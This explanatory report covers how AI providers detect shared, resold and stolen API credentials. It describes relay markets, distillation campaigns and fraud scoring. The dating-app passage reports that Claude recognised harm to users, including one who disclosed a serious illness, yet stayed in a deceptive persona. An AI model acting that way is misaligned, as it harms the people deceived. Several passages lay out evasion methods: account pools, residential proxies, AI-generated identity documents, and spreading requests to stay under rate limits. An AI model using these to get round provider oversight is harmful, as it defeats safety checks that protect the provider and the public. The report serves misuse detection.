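# Detecting shared, resold and abused API credentials for frontier AI models

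## What counts as credential abuse, and what can a provider see?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models on the market. Much of this access is through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests to a model and receive answers. Every request carries a credential, usually a long secret string, and the provider (the company that serves the model and sees the requests) answers anyone who presents a valid one. Credential abuse occurs when people lend, sell or steal credentials, or when one operator collects many of them to escape the limits that the provider set for each customer.

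Detection is hard because a credential identifies an account, while most of the provider's rules apply to people and companies. An account may legitimately be used by several hundred people, or it may be one of several hundred that a single person controls.

### How customers get access

A person or company opens an account. For business customers, the account is usually an "organisation", a billing unit with a payment method, members and often internal subdivisions (workspaces or projects). Members create API keys inside it, and one organisation can hold many keys. Several companies can also share an organisation. Under its Services Agreement, OpenAI lets a customer's affiliated companies use the same organisation ID and holds the customer liable for what they do.

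Individuals more often buy a subscription at a fixed monthly price. When they sign in, the browser or app receives a session token or subscription token, a temporary string that stands in for the password. ("Token" also means the fragment of text by which providers measure and bill API use.) A heavy user may find a subscription much cheaper than metered API use, so subscription tokens have their own resale value.

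People can also use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, cloud platforms that host the models and sell access to them. These customers identify themselves with a cloud access key, and the cloud company bills them and runs their accounts.

### Why safety depends on per-customer limits

Providers apply many of their controls to individual accounts. Rate limits cap requests or tokens per minute, spending caps limit the bill, and regional restrictions exclude customers in unsupported countries. Providers also keep a record of each account's violations and can ban the account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate when the company wants to verify their identity and how they use the service. Providers can also limit a model to certain customers, as Anthropic does by offering Claude Mythos 5 only to approved partners.

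A model can refuse an openly harmful request from any account, but many requests are harmful only in context. For example, probing a company's servers for weaknesses is routine work if the company hired the person asking, but otherwise a crime. To tell the difference, a provider has to look at who holds the account and what other requests the account has sent.

That evidence becomes unreliable once the credential changes hands. If a verified customer passes a key to a friend, the identity check describes the wrong person. A banned user who borrows a key starts again with a clean record. If an operator spreads one project over forty accounts, each account's record holds roughly a fortieth of the evidence, and perhaps none contains enough to prompt a review.

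### Five kinds of abuse

| Case | What happens | Who bears the harm | The account holder is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casual sharing | A subscriber or employee lets a friend or colleague use the same login or key | Mostly the provider, which loses a sale | A culprit, usually a minor one |
| Unauthorised resale | An account holder sells strangers the use of its credential | The provider, and sometimes the buyers | A culprit |
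| Account farming | An operator opens many accounts under false or borrowed identities, to use or to sell | The provider, and anyone whose identity the operator borrowed | A culprit, though the person named on the account may be a victim |
| Stolen credentials | An outsider gets hold of a key or token and uses it | The account holder, and whoever the thief attacks | A victim |
| Distributed misuse | An operator splits forbidden activity over many accounts so that no single one looks unusual | The targets of the activity | A culprit, unless the operator stole the accounts |

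The categories overlap because some describe how a credential changed hands and others describe what somebody did with it. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes commercial services that resell access to frontier models, spread their traffic over different accounts and cloud platforms, and sometimes run on accounts that attackers have broken into. A customer may use such a service for distributed misuse. Of the five cases, all but casual sharing could turn up in one network (the next section describes how large these networks get).

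Distinguishing them is still worthwhile because the right response differs so much. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case of theft in which criminals, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group, obtained targets' AI API keys through the targets' software vendors. They used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The misuse appeared under the name of a company whose only involvement was having bought software from a vendor with poor security. A ban would have stopped the attacker but also cut off the company.

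In distributed misuse, by contrast, the operator may pay full price for every request, so the provider loses no revenue and the payment records look normal. The misuse harms outsiders, or harms the provider less directly, as in illicit distillation, where a competitor secretly trains its own model on the answers.

People who buy from a reseller can also be victims. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied relays, which are servers that forward customers' requests to a provider using credentials the customers do not hold. Providers save computation by caching the long openings that many prompts share, and they separate these caches by account. When two customers of a relay appear to the provider as one account, one can send a text and learn from the cached-token count in the reply whether the other has already sent it. The researchers tested five open-source gateways with both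 OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five leaked this information when customers shared a credential. A buyer's confidential prompts are therefore exposed to the relay operator, who handles them, and to some degree to the relay's other customers.

### What the contracts forbid and what they allow

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement has the most detailed prohibitions. Customers may not share login credentials between multiple users, resell or lease access to an account, or buy, sell or transfer API keys. They also may not set up their use of the service to avoid usage limits. A revised agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms. OpenAI's terms for customers buying through Carahsoft, a reseller to US government agencies, contain the same ban on trading keys. OpenAI also does not recognise any sale, gift or transfer of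 prepaid service credits.

Anthropic's commercial terms are shorter on this point and bar customers from reselling the service "except as expressly approved by Anthropic". ConductAtlas recorded that the version dated June 2025 was still in place in late October 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individuals, are stricter. They forbid sharing a login or an API key with anyone, and they allow automated access only through an API key or with explicit permission. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* describes a February 2026 clarification that restricted the use of subscription tokens in outside software such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

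Google's general API terms (2021) require customers to keep credentials confidential and forbid them to mask their identity, circumvent limits or sublicense an API. Google specifies that the ban on sublicensing prevents customers from offering third parties a product that "functions substantially the same as the APIs". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) add to these rules by restricting customers, and the applications they offer to others, to supported regions.

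This functional test is probably the clearest public statement of a line that all three companies draw somewhere. All of them let customers use the API to build products for their own users. A tutoring company may send questions from ten thousand pupils through a single key, and the number of pupils alone doesn't break any rule. A company that passes on raw requests for a fee is reselling. A rebranded chat window that adds little else falls in between, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it counts as reselling.

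Some resale is authorised. Carahsoft sells Anthropic services to government buyers, OpenAI's agreement provides for customers who pay through a reseller, and the German edition of Google's cloud service terms (*Dienstspezifische Nutzungsbedingungen*) allows for partner and reseller programmes. But ordinary government buyers of Google's cloud services may not resell or sublicense them. Permission to resell is given in a separate agreement and can't be seen in the traffic, so a provider that correctly detects reselling still has to check the contract to tell whether it is authorised.

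The contracts don't distinguish well between victims and culprits. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold the customer responsible for all activity under its account, and Anthropic also holds it responsible for the fees. On paper, a company is therefore liable for what a thief does with its key, although both providers also require customers to report a compromise promptly. The threshold for suspension is low. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the use restrictions, and accepts no liability for resulting losses. Google may also suspend on a reasonable belief, and without notice. OpenAI commits to reasonable efforts to give notice and, in a security emergency, to keep the suspension narrow.

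### Honest traffic that looks like abuse

Model routers, which give customers one account and one bill for many providers' models, are the hardest case. They are technically relays, and to a provider, a router with permission can look much like a reseller without it. Both may use one credential to send traffic at all hours, on many topics and in many languages. OpenRouter, the best-known router, reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users. Sun and colleagues quote these figures alongside an independent estimate that its earlier volume was near 2% of the world's total.

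An honest router usually cannot give each customer a separate identity at the provider. Sun and colleagues found that none of the five gateways tied customers to separate provider credentials by default, and providers limit the number of identities available anyway. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and does not sell extra organisations self-serve. Anthropic separates them by workspace on its own API and allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation. Even a careful router with more than 100 customers therefore has to put some of them under a shared identity, unless customers bring their own keys.

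Company gateways raise the same problem on a smaller scale. To control spending and keep logs, a large employer often routes all staff requests through an internal server that holds the key. The provider sees one credential used by hundreds of people, perhaps in several countries.

An agency that builds software for clients produces the opposite pattern. It may run a dozen accounts from one office, pay for several of them with one card and sign in to each from the same laptop, which is roughly what account farming looks like. Network evidence is harder to interpret at universities, where thousands of students can reach the internet through a handful of public IP addresses, so fifty accounts on one address may belong to fifty different students.

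Automated agents are programs in which a model works through a long task by itself. One developer's agents can send requests around the clock, many in parallel, from a rented server in another country. A detector tuned on human chat habits, which include breaks for sleep, would mistake this traffic for many users. If the agents run on a subscription token, even a single honest customer may be in breach of the terms.

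### What a provider records

Google's Gemini terms list the data the company collects from paying customers. The list includes account information and settings, billing history, token counts for each prompt and response, authentication details, errors, and instances when a safety filter was triggered. Google may also collect device identifiers, identifiers from cookies or tokens, and IP addresses (the network addresses from which requests arrive). Any web service can also record the time of each request and the client software's self-reported name, which is normally sent in the request's header.

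When a person signs up or signs in through a browser, the provider can collect cookies, device details and a payment method. An API request from a server includes little more than the key, an IP address, a timestamp, the name of the client software and the text itself. If the request passes through a relay, the address and software name are the relay's. The provider therefore collects most of its evidence about identity at registration, and the later requests that show how the account is used do little to identify the user.

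The text of prompts and responses could fill some of this gap, where the provider keeps it and is allowed to use it. For paid use, Google logs prompts and responses for a limited period, solely to detect and prevent violations of its Prohibited Use Policy and to make legally required disclosures. Unauthorised resale breaches the API terms but may not violate that policy, so it is unclear whether Google may search the logged text for signs of resale. For unpaid use, human reviewers may read prompts, but Google first disconnects the text from the account and the key, so reviewers cannot directly trace what they notice to a customer.

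### Where the provider sees less

Some business customers negotiate zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as not storing prompts or responses "at rest" (roughly, on disk) after the response is returned. The provider can still screen the text while it answers. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which automatically label exchanges as harmful or not, and makes exceptions to zero retention to meet legal duties and combat misuse.

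Such an account can therefore still build up a misuse record, but the provider cannot search its past prompts because the text is not kept. If an investigator finds a distinctive prompt in one confirmed account of a pool (a set of credentials over which one operator spreads requests), they cannot find out which zero-retention accounts also sent it. The stored classifier results cover only what the classifier was checking for at the time, which probably did not include resale.

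Sales through cloud platforms split the evidence of abuse between two companies. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that it has no access to customers' Bedrock and Vertex AI instances, including their inputs and outputs. The cloud company has the billing relationship and the network logs, while Anthropic has experience recognizing abuse of its models. An operator who buys partly from Anthropic and partly through a cloud leaves some of the evidence with each. The cloud company may not be reading prompts either. As of September 2025, Google exempted Vertex AI customers with invoiced billing from prompt logging for abuse monitoring of its own models, and let other customers apply to opt out. Invoiced customers tend to be large, and the exemption also covers prompts sent by a thief using a key stolen from one of them.

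Anthropic has tried to regain some of this visibility for its most capable models. Its terms let it designate "Covered Models" and retain and review their inputs and outputs, including on cloud platforms, even when a customer has a zero-retention agreement. In June 2026 it set a minimum retention period of 30 days for these models. Businesses objected. In September, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company was backing away from the requirement and preparing a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, meant to eventually give customers the privacy of zero retention. Anthropic still has the contractual right to retain this data, but customers' resistance suggests that detection methods that depend on stored text will not cover every account and may miss some of the largest.

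### How to count a detector's mistakes

Any detector will make errors, because records are incomplete and many honest accounts look like abusive ones. A single "accuracy" figure doesn't show the errors that matter, so three other measures are more useful. The base rate is the share of all accounts that are abusive. The false-positive rate is the share of honest accounts that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive.

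A hypothetical provider has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are abusive, a base rate of 1%. Its detector catches 90 of the abusive accounts. It wrongly flags only 2% of the 9,900 honest accounts, but that is 198 accounts. Its precision is therefore 90 out of 288, or about 31%, which means more than two thirds of the flagged customers did nothing wrong.

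## Who resells access, and how large are the networks?

Providers don't publish how common resale is, so evidence about the size of the trade comes from reporters and security firms who investigated sellers, academics who bought access and tested it, and Anthropic's disclosures about accounts it banned.

### The supply chain

The most detailed description comes from Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who wrote in 2026 for the newsletter ChinaTalk about the relays that Chinese developers call "transfer stations". Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies more than half owned by firms based in unsupported regions. The relays run on servers abroad and let customers pay in renminbi through WeChat or Alipay, without a foreign bank card.

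Few participants run the whole chain. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, using phone numbers from services that receive sign-up texts and payment cards from separate card merchants. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian describes two ways around such checks, using AI-generated documents and faces or having agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass the check in person. She cites a precedent from Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their irises, in which black-market dealers sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30.

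The relay operator uses these suppliers and sells to individual developers, companies, app builders and smaller resellers. If a provider bans the operator's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian thinks the chain can produce a new relay within hours.

Qian relied partly on informal conversations, and the education company DeepLearning.AI cautions in its summary, *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, that her report rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. Other investigators have reported many of the same findings, though. Matt Lenhard, whose inquiry Willison (2026) summarised, drew mainly on a Chinese-language forum thread and traced cheap access to free trials, unprotected customer-support chatbots, stolen cards and reversed card payments. Most of the relays he studied ran on one-api or new-api, two open-source programs with legitimate uses. *Real Money,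 Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of the 17 relays it identified also ran on software of this kind. An operator therefore needs little engineering skill, but accounts are scarce.

### Prices and how sellers reach them

Qian reports that a dollar's worth of tokens usually sells for one renminbi, and that discounts range from 70 to 90% off official prices. Okta, a company that sells sign-in software, found the same range in 2026 when it examined advertisements on underground forums and messaging apps. The lowest price it reported was from Poison Claude, a service that claimed on its website to charge 5 to 15% of the official per-token price. Poison Claude was a small seller, with 881 users according to a status page its operators had left exposed. A second service, Ecomagent, had fewer than 1,000. Both belong to the English-language market, which Okta believes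 is much smaller than the Chinese-language one.

Poison Claude attributed its prices to collecting cloud accounts with promotional credit. Amazon was then offering new customers $100, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. At 10% of the official price, a reseller earns $10 from each $100 of credit, so it profits only if it can get that credit for less than $10. Startup programmes are worth far more to a reseller. Google offers AI startups up to $350,000 in credits, and Ecomagent attributed its discounts to startup credit.

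Sellers also get cheap access by dividing one $200 monthly subscription among several customers, buying up unused quota, and claiming educational discounts. Some use stolen cards or hijacked accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions a victim whose bill reached nearly $1 million. Qian couldn't establish how much of the supply is stolen, and therefore how many of the accounts in a pool belong to victims.

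Operators can also make money by charging for an expensive model while serving a cheap one, or by saving customers' conversations and selling them. Developers told Qian that the discount is there to attract customers and the profit really comes from the saved conversations, though she could not verify that operators sell them systematically. Anthropic has since reported that the Chinese company SenseTime was training on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' traffic.

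Some relays charge the full price or more. One in the study by Zhang and colleagues sold Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at about seven times the official rate, so low prices were evidently not what attracted its customers.

### Who buys

Many buyers are researchers. Zhang and colleagues searched the code published with papers from two large 2024 AI conferences. They found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which called at least one relay. They then searched for the same relay addresses elsewhere, which brought the total to 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access. A relay's traffic therefore probably includes a good deal of ordinary science, sent by people who would have bought direct access if they could.

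Other buyers want privacy, and Okta notes that many of these services take cryptocurrency and ask for no personal information. A relay also lets anyone the provider has banned regain access. Some buyers want model outputs in bulk to train their own models.

### What buyers receive

Zhang and colleagues tested three of their 17 relays between September and December 2025. (Qian's article says they audited all 17.) They bought access to eight models from each, for 24 combinations in total. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations (46%) failed. In a trial on endpoints the researchers had built, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so false alarms would explain at most about one of the eleven failures.

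Some of the failures look like fraud. Two relays that advertised GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But in four of the eleven cases, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Those relays may have sent requests to whatever model they had available, or LLMmap may misidentify closely related models.

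A relay can also pass the identity test and still deliver poor answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through Google's own API but about 37% through each of the three relays, even though LLMmap identified the model as genuine. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays had cut the model's reasoning budget to save money. They also conclude that price does not predict quality, but their regression has only 24 data points, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

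Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, studied price more directly. They bought GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both from 20 relays, ten that charged less than the official APIs and ten that charged the same or more. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, asked each question five times, and compared the relay's score with the official one. The test flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. A gap that size could arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. In one of the worst cases, a cheap relay's "Opus 5" answered 41% correctly, while the official model got every question right.

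When the researchers repeated the test on 35 relay-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, five pairs were no longer flagged and two were newly flagged. Some of these results were borderline and moved only slightly. Others changed a lot, perhaps because the relay had switched suppliers. The test also misses partial substitution by a closely related model. In a simulation where a quarter of the answers sold as GPT-6 Astra came from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test raised a flag in only 4% of runs.

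Wu and colleagues also looked for sabotage and overcharging. They screened 3,332 responses to coding and setup questions for malicious additions and confirmed none, though a malicious operator may not act on simple questions from a new account. Overcharging looked more likely, because five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. For one question, the official API reported 36 input tokens and three relays reported about 4,417. The extra tokens might be a hidden instruction that the relay adds to every request, or they might not exist. The researchers could check both the surplus and the account balance at only one relay, and it charged the customer for the extra tokens.

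Neither sample represents the whole market. Zhang and colleagues found their relays through academic code. Wu and colleagues included only English-language sites that took cards or PayPal, which excludes most of the trade Qian describes. Still, relays clearly do substitute models, and this makes the market's size harder to estimate. A request diverted to a cheap open model never reaches the provider named in the request, so a relay's sales can greatly exceed the traffic that provider could detect.

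### Free access turned into an API

A related trade needs no paid account. Many companies let people use a model for free on a website or app, and a programmer can write software that imitates the app and offers this free access to other programs as an API. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, counted such software on GitHub. Their searches matched 5,181 repositories, of which they kept 513 that accepted outside requests, passed them to a free product and returned the answers. These projects drew on 64 services.

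Of these projects, 93% dated from 2026, and about half appeared between August and October. The growth is less dramatic than it sounds because many repositories contain code copied from others, and the median project has one star (GitHub's form of bookmark). The researchers also followed 199 projects for three months after the month of their creation, and 55% saw no further work. Attention is concentrated on a few large projects, three of which have more than 30,000 stars each. The study measures available software, not traffic, so it can't show how much free use these projects consume.

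The software selected or rotated between accounts on 304 of the 1,588 routes the researchers traced (about 19%), which is relevant to detection. An operator who downloads one of these projects gets a simple tool for managing a pool of accounts and only has to supply the accounts. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 50 restricted passing the service on to others, but only 35 restricted holding several accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly.

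The projects most often targeted the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, with 105 using its website. Google's Gemini supplied 86, Alibaba's Qwen 57 and ChatGPT 37. Companies that Anthropic accuses of using false accounts to take its models' answers are also losing free computation to the same kind of operator.

### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed

The largest published numbers concern illicit distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the US Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports the letter's figures. Anthropic's September report covered Alibaba again, gave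 new figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and added Zhipu and Xiaomi.

The table counts exchanges, each made up of one request and its answer. The last column shows exchanges per account per day where Anthropic gave the number of exchanges, accounts and days.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **February 2026** | | | | |
| DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 | not stated | unknown |
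| Moonshot | hundreds | over 3.4 million | not stated | unknown |
| MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million | not stated | unknown |
| All three together | about 24,000 | over 16 million | not stated | unknown (about 670 per account in all) |
| **June 2026 letter** | | | | |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | about 25,000 | 28.8 million | 45 | about 26 |
| **September 2026** | | | | |
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 | about 860 |
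| Alibaba, May to July | not stated | over 151 million | up to 92 | unknown |
| Zhipu, cleaning of reasoning transcripts | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 | under 6 |
| Moonshot, May to July | not stated | over 23 million | up to 92 | unknown |
| DeepSeek, July | not stated | over 12.1 million | 14 | unknown |

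Even on Alibaba's busiest day, each account averaged only one exchange every 100 seconds. That rate would not trigger a limit on requests per minute, and an honest developer running a few automated agents could match it. Moonshot's accounts averaged about one request every four hours, which would not trigger any ordinary rate limit.

These averages probably understate how busy the accounts were. Some totals may include accounts that Anthropic banned early, in which case fewer were working at any one time. If each of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts had lasted only one of the ten days, it would have sent about 56 requests that day. The accounts may also have sent requests for other people. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used were also forwarding requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and the February post describes one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with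 unrelated customers' requests. An account that sent six requests a day for Moonshot could have been sending hundreds for others. A rate limit might then catch the account, but its record would contain little sign of Moonshot's involvement.

The Alibaba rows overlap and should not be added together. Comparing them suggests rapid growth. The June letter implies about 640,000 exchanges a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, the campaign would have needed roughly 2.2 million a day from 6 June onwards, more than three times as many. Alternatively, Anthropic may have later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

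The accounts also differed in what they sent. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added the same fixed instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before the answer. Moonshot forwarded to Claude some of the requests that customers had sent to its own model, Kimi, without telling them. It showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least part of the results for training. DeepSeek reportedly did the same with selected users of coding tools. These requests come from real people with real tasks, so each one looks like honest use on its own. The forwarding also exposed customers' data to Anthropic, including internal code and live passwords from an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who believed that only Moonshot could see them.

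According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company. The relay sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that the relay's purpose is to harvest customers' conversations. If so, a lab can gather training data from people who pay to use its relay.

Other American providers have made similar complaints. TechInformed reported in 2026 that OpenAI, in a 12 February memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives, accused DeepSeek of using new methods to hide its activity and of going through third parties to mask where requests came from. Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. TechInformed doesn't give the number of accounts involved for either company, so per-account figures can't be calculated.

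### Uses other than distillation

Anthropic's September report also describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run a network of more than 20 dating apps, whose members it advertised as human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people, who paid for in-app coins to continue. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time. The studio got its access through Chinese resellers and rotated it across many throwaway accounts.

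No single conversation revealed the fraud. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the payments nor the deception appeared in the text. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

Two cases from biology show how a relay obscures who is asking. In one, an account had served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application proposed experiments on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and Anthropic's automatic safety checks did not block the work. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientist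 meant harm. But the account's history, which might have helped to judge the request, mixed together the activity of all these customers, and the hour of virology was a tiny part of it.

The other case began when Anthropic's checks blocked a request for help with a grant application proposing to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate, some of whom had links to military institutions. The platform disguised its location and used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Its developers also used resellers and false accounts for their own programming work. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had found. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

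Both biology cases involved negligible volume compared with Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, so a provider that ranked pools by size would get to them last, if at all.

### Disputes over the disclosures

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, say that Alibaba had not answered their request for comment by 25 June. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common industry technique. Anthropic's September report later named SenseTime.

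Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence", but the evidence it describes varies in strength. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through request metadata (the technical details sent along with a request), and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Those links are strong if accurate. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of requests with the company's product plans, which is weaker evidence by itself, but it also had metadata. It also says that industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms in some cases. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can assess only the kinds of evidence it describes.

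Qian objects that Anthropic's February post and an April 2026 White House memo on distillation both treated relays as tools that a few Chinese labs designed for extraction. She argues that the labs are customers in a much larger market that mostly serves ordinary developers. Anthropic wrote that the 20,000-account network mixed in unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder. On Qian's reading, serving those customers was the network's business, and any concealment was a side effect. Anthropic's September report is closer to her view, since it describes shared relay networks serving a variety of organisations and a secondary market in logs. If she is right, most of the accounts in such a network have no connection to any lab, and the network would keep running even if every lab were stopped.

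Critics have also questioned Anthropic's motives, and some call it hypocritical to object to this use of its outputs when AI developers routinely train on other people's copyrighted work. Erik Cambria, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNBC that "the boundary between legitimate use and adversarial exploitation is often blurry". The boundary is blurry for distillation in general, but less so for opening thousands of accounts under false identities.

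The more serious charge is that the disclosures serve a campaign for tighter controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested this as a possible reason for their timing. Anthropic openly makes the connection in its February post, where it argues that Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, that taking them at scale requires advanced chips, and that distillation therefore strengthens the case for controls.

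Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, which gives it a reason to publicise Chinese labs more than other abusers, so its disclosures are a poor guide to who makes up the market. That interest is less of a reason to doubt the traffic counts, which describe activity on Anthropic's own servers. The chip argument also depends on the harvested answers having made the Chinese models substantially better. As evidence, Anthropic cites its own experiments, in which fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected produced significant gains.

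## What can be caught at sign-up and payment?

Resellers and distillers lose accounts to bans, so they have to keep opening new ones. Each time, they must supply an email address, and often a phone number and a card, and connect from some device and network. Online shops have long checked these details, mainly to catch stolen cards. AI providers can use the same methods, but they must also look for customers who pay in full under a false identity.

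Operators prepare for these checks. In its September report, Anthropic describes a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba that relied on disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through household internet connections.

### What goes into a fraud score

A fraud system combines the details of a sign-up or payment into one number, an estimate of how likely it is to be fraudulent.

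Some of the details come from the device and network. A web page can read the browser version, time zone, language and screen size, and combine them into a device fingerprint that often stays the same after the user deletes cookies or opens another account. The IP address gives a rough location and may belong to a home, a data centre or a known VPN (a service that sends traffic through its own addresses). Residential proxies make the IP address less informative. Okta warns that their addresses often have little or no history of abuse, which makes them risky to block.

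The first digits of a card number identify the issuing bank, its country and often the type of card, such as credit or prepaid. In some countries the bank also checks whether the billing address matches, but a thief who has the owner's address can pass this check. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's report ran a shop that sold stolen card records with issuer data, the holder's personal details and a map of victims' addresses.

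Providers can also check the reputation of the email address and phone number. An address from a domain that hands out throwaway accounts is suspicious, as is a phone number that a banned account has used.

Velocity rules count how often something happens within a set time, such as how many accounts one device opens or how many cards it tries in an hour. They take advantage of attackers' limited resources. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) lists a limited supply of cards among the main constraints on a card fraudster, and account farmers are similarly limited by their supply of phone numbers and devices.

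Providers need to count sign-up attempts from each IP address by day and month as well as by hour, because a careful operator can space them out to stay under an hourly limit. Okta studied sign-ups at an AI video company that offers free trials and found over 105,000 automated attempts from 251 IP addresses between June 2023 and July 2026. That is about 418 per address, far more than a household would make. The attempts probably came in bursts, but if they had been spread evenly, each address would have made only one every two or three days, and an hourly limit would have missed them all.

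### One sign-up, scored step by step

Suppose that 1% of a provider's sign-ups are abusive, and that the provider knows from past cases how common each detail is among abusive and honest sign-ups. Dividing a detail's frequency among abusive sign-ups by its frequency among honest ones shows how strongly it points to abuse. The provider then multiplies the odds of abuse by that ratio to update its estimate. The figures below are invented.

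| Detail of the sign-up | Share of abusive sign-ups | Share of honest sign-ups | Odds multiplied by | Estimated chance of abuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing known yet | | | | 1% |
| Address belongs to a commercial VPN | 40% | 8% | 5 | 5% |
| Disposable email domain | 30% | 3% | 10 | 34% |
| Prepaid virtual card from another country | 24% | 8% | 3 | 60% |
| Mobile number in use for years | 20% | 80% | 1/4 | 27% |
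| Fifth account from this device in an hour | 20% | 1% | 20 | 88% |

The provider might admit anyone below 20%, ask for identification between 20% and 80%, and refuse the rest. It would refuse this applicant because of the velocity count, although a teacher setting up accounts for a class could produce the same count.

The arithmetic also makes a serious error by treating the details as independent. A person who cares about privacy may well use a VPN, a throwaway address and a virtual card together. Suppose the combination occurs in 6% of abusive sign-ups and 1% of honest ones. The three details together should then multiply the odds of abuse by 6, rather than by the 150 used in the table, and the final estimate drops from 88% to 23%.

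Fraud teams therefore usually train a statistical model to learn such combinations. The system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), for instance, scores transactions with a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees.

### Labels that arrive late or never

To train such a model, a company needs past cases labeled as fraudulent or legitimate. For card payments, the label often comes from a chargeback, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank takes the money back from the seller.

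*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a working system, only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, while most took up to a week or ten days. Some disputes take far longer. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly observe results for 120 days or more when they evaluate a fraud model.

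Investigators supply labels faster, but they can check only a small number of alerts, and the current model chooses which ones. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a proposal by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues to train two card-fraud models, one on investigators' recent findings and the other on the much larger and older set of delayed labels. If a single model were trained on everything, the few recent cases would have little influence.

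The 2018 system combines the two scores as a weighted average:

combined score = *w* × feedback score + (1 − *w*) × delayed score

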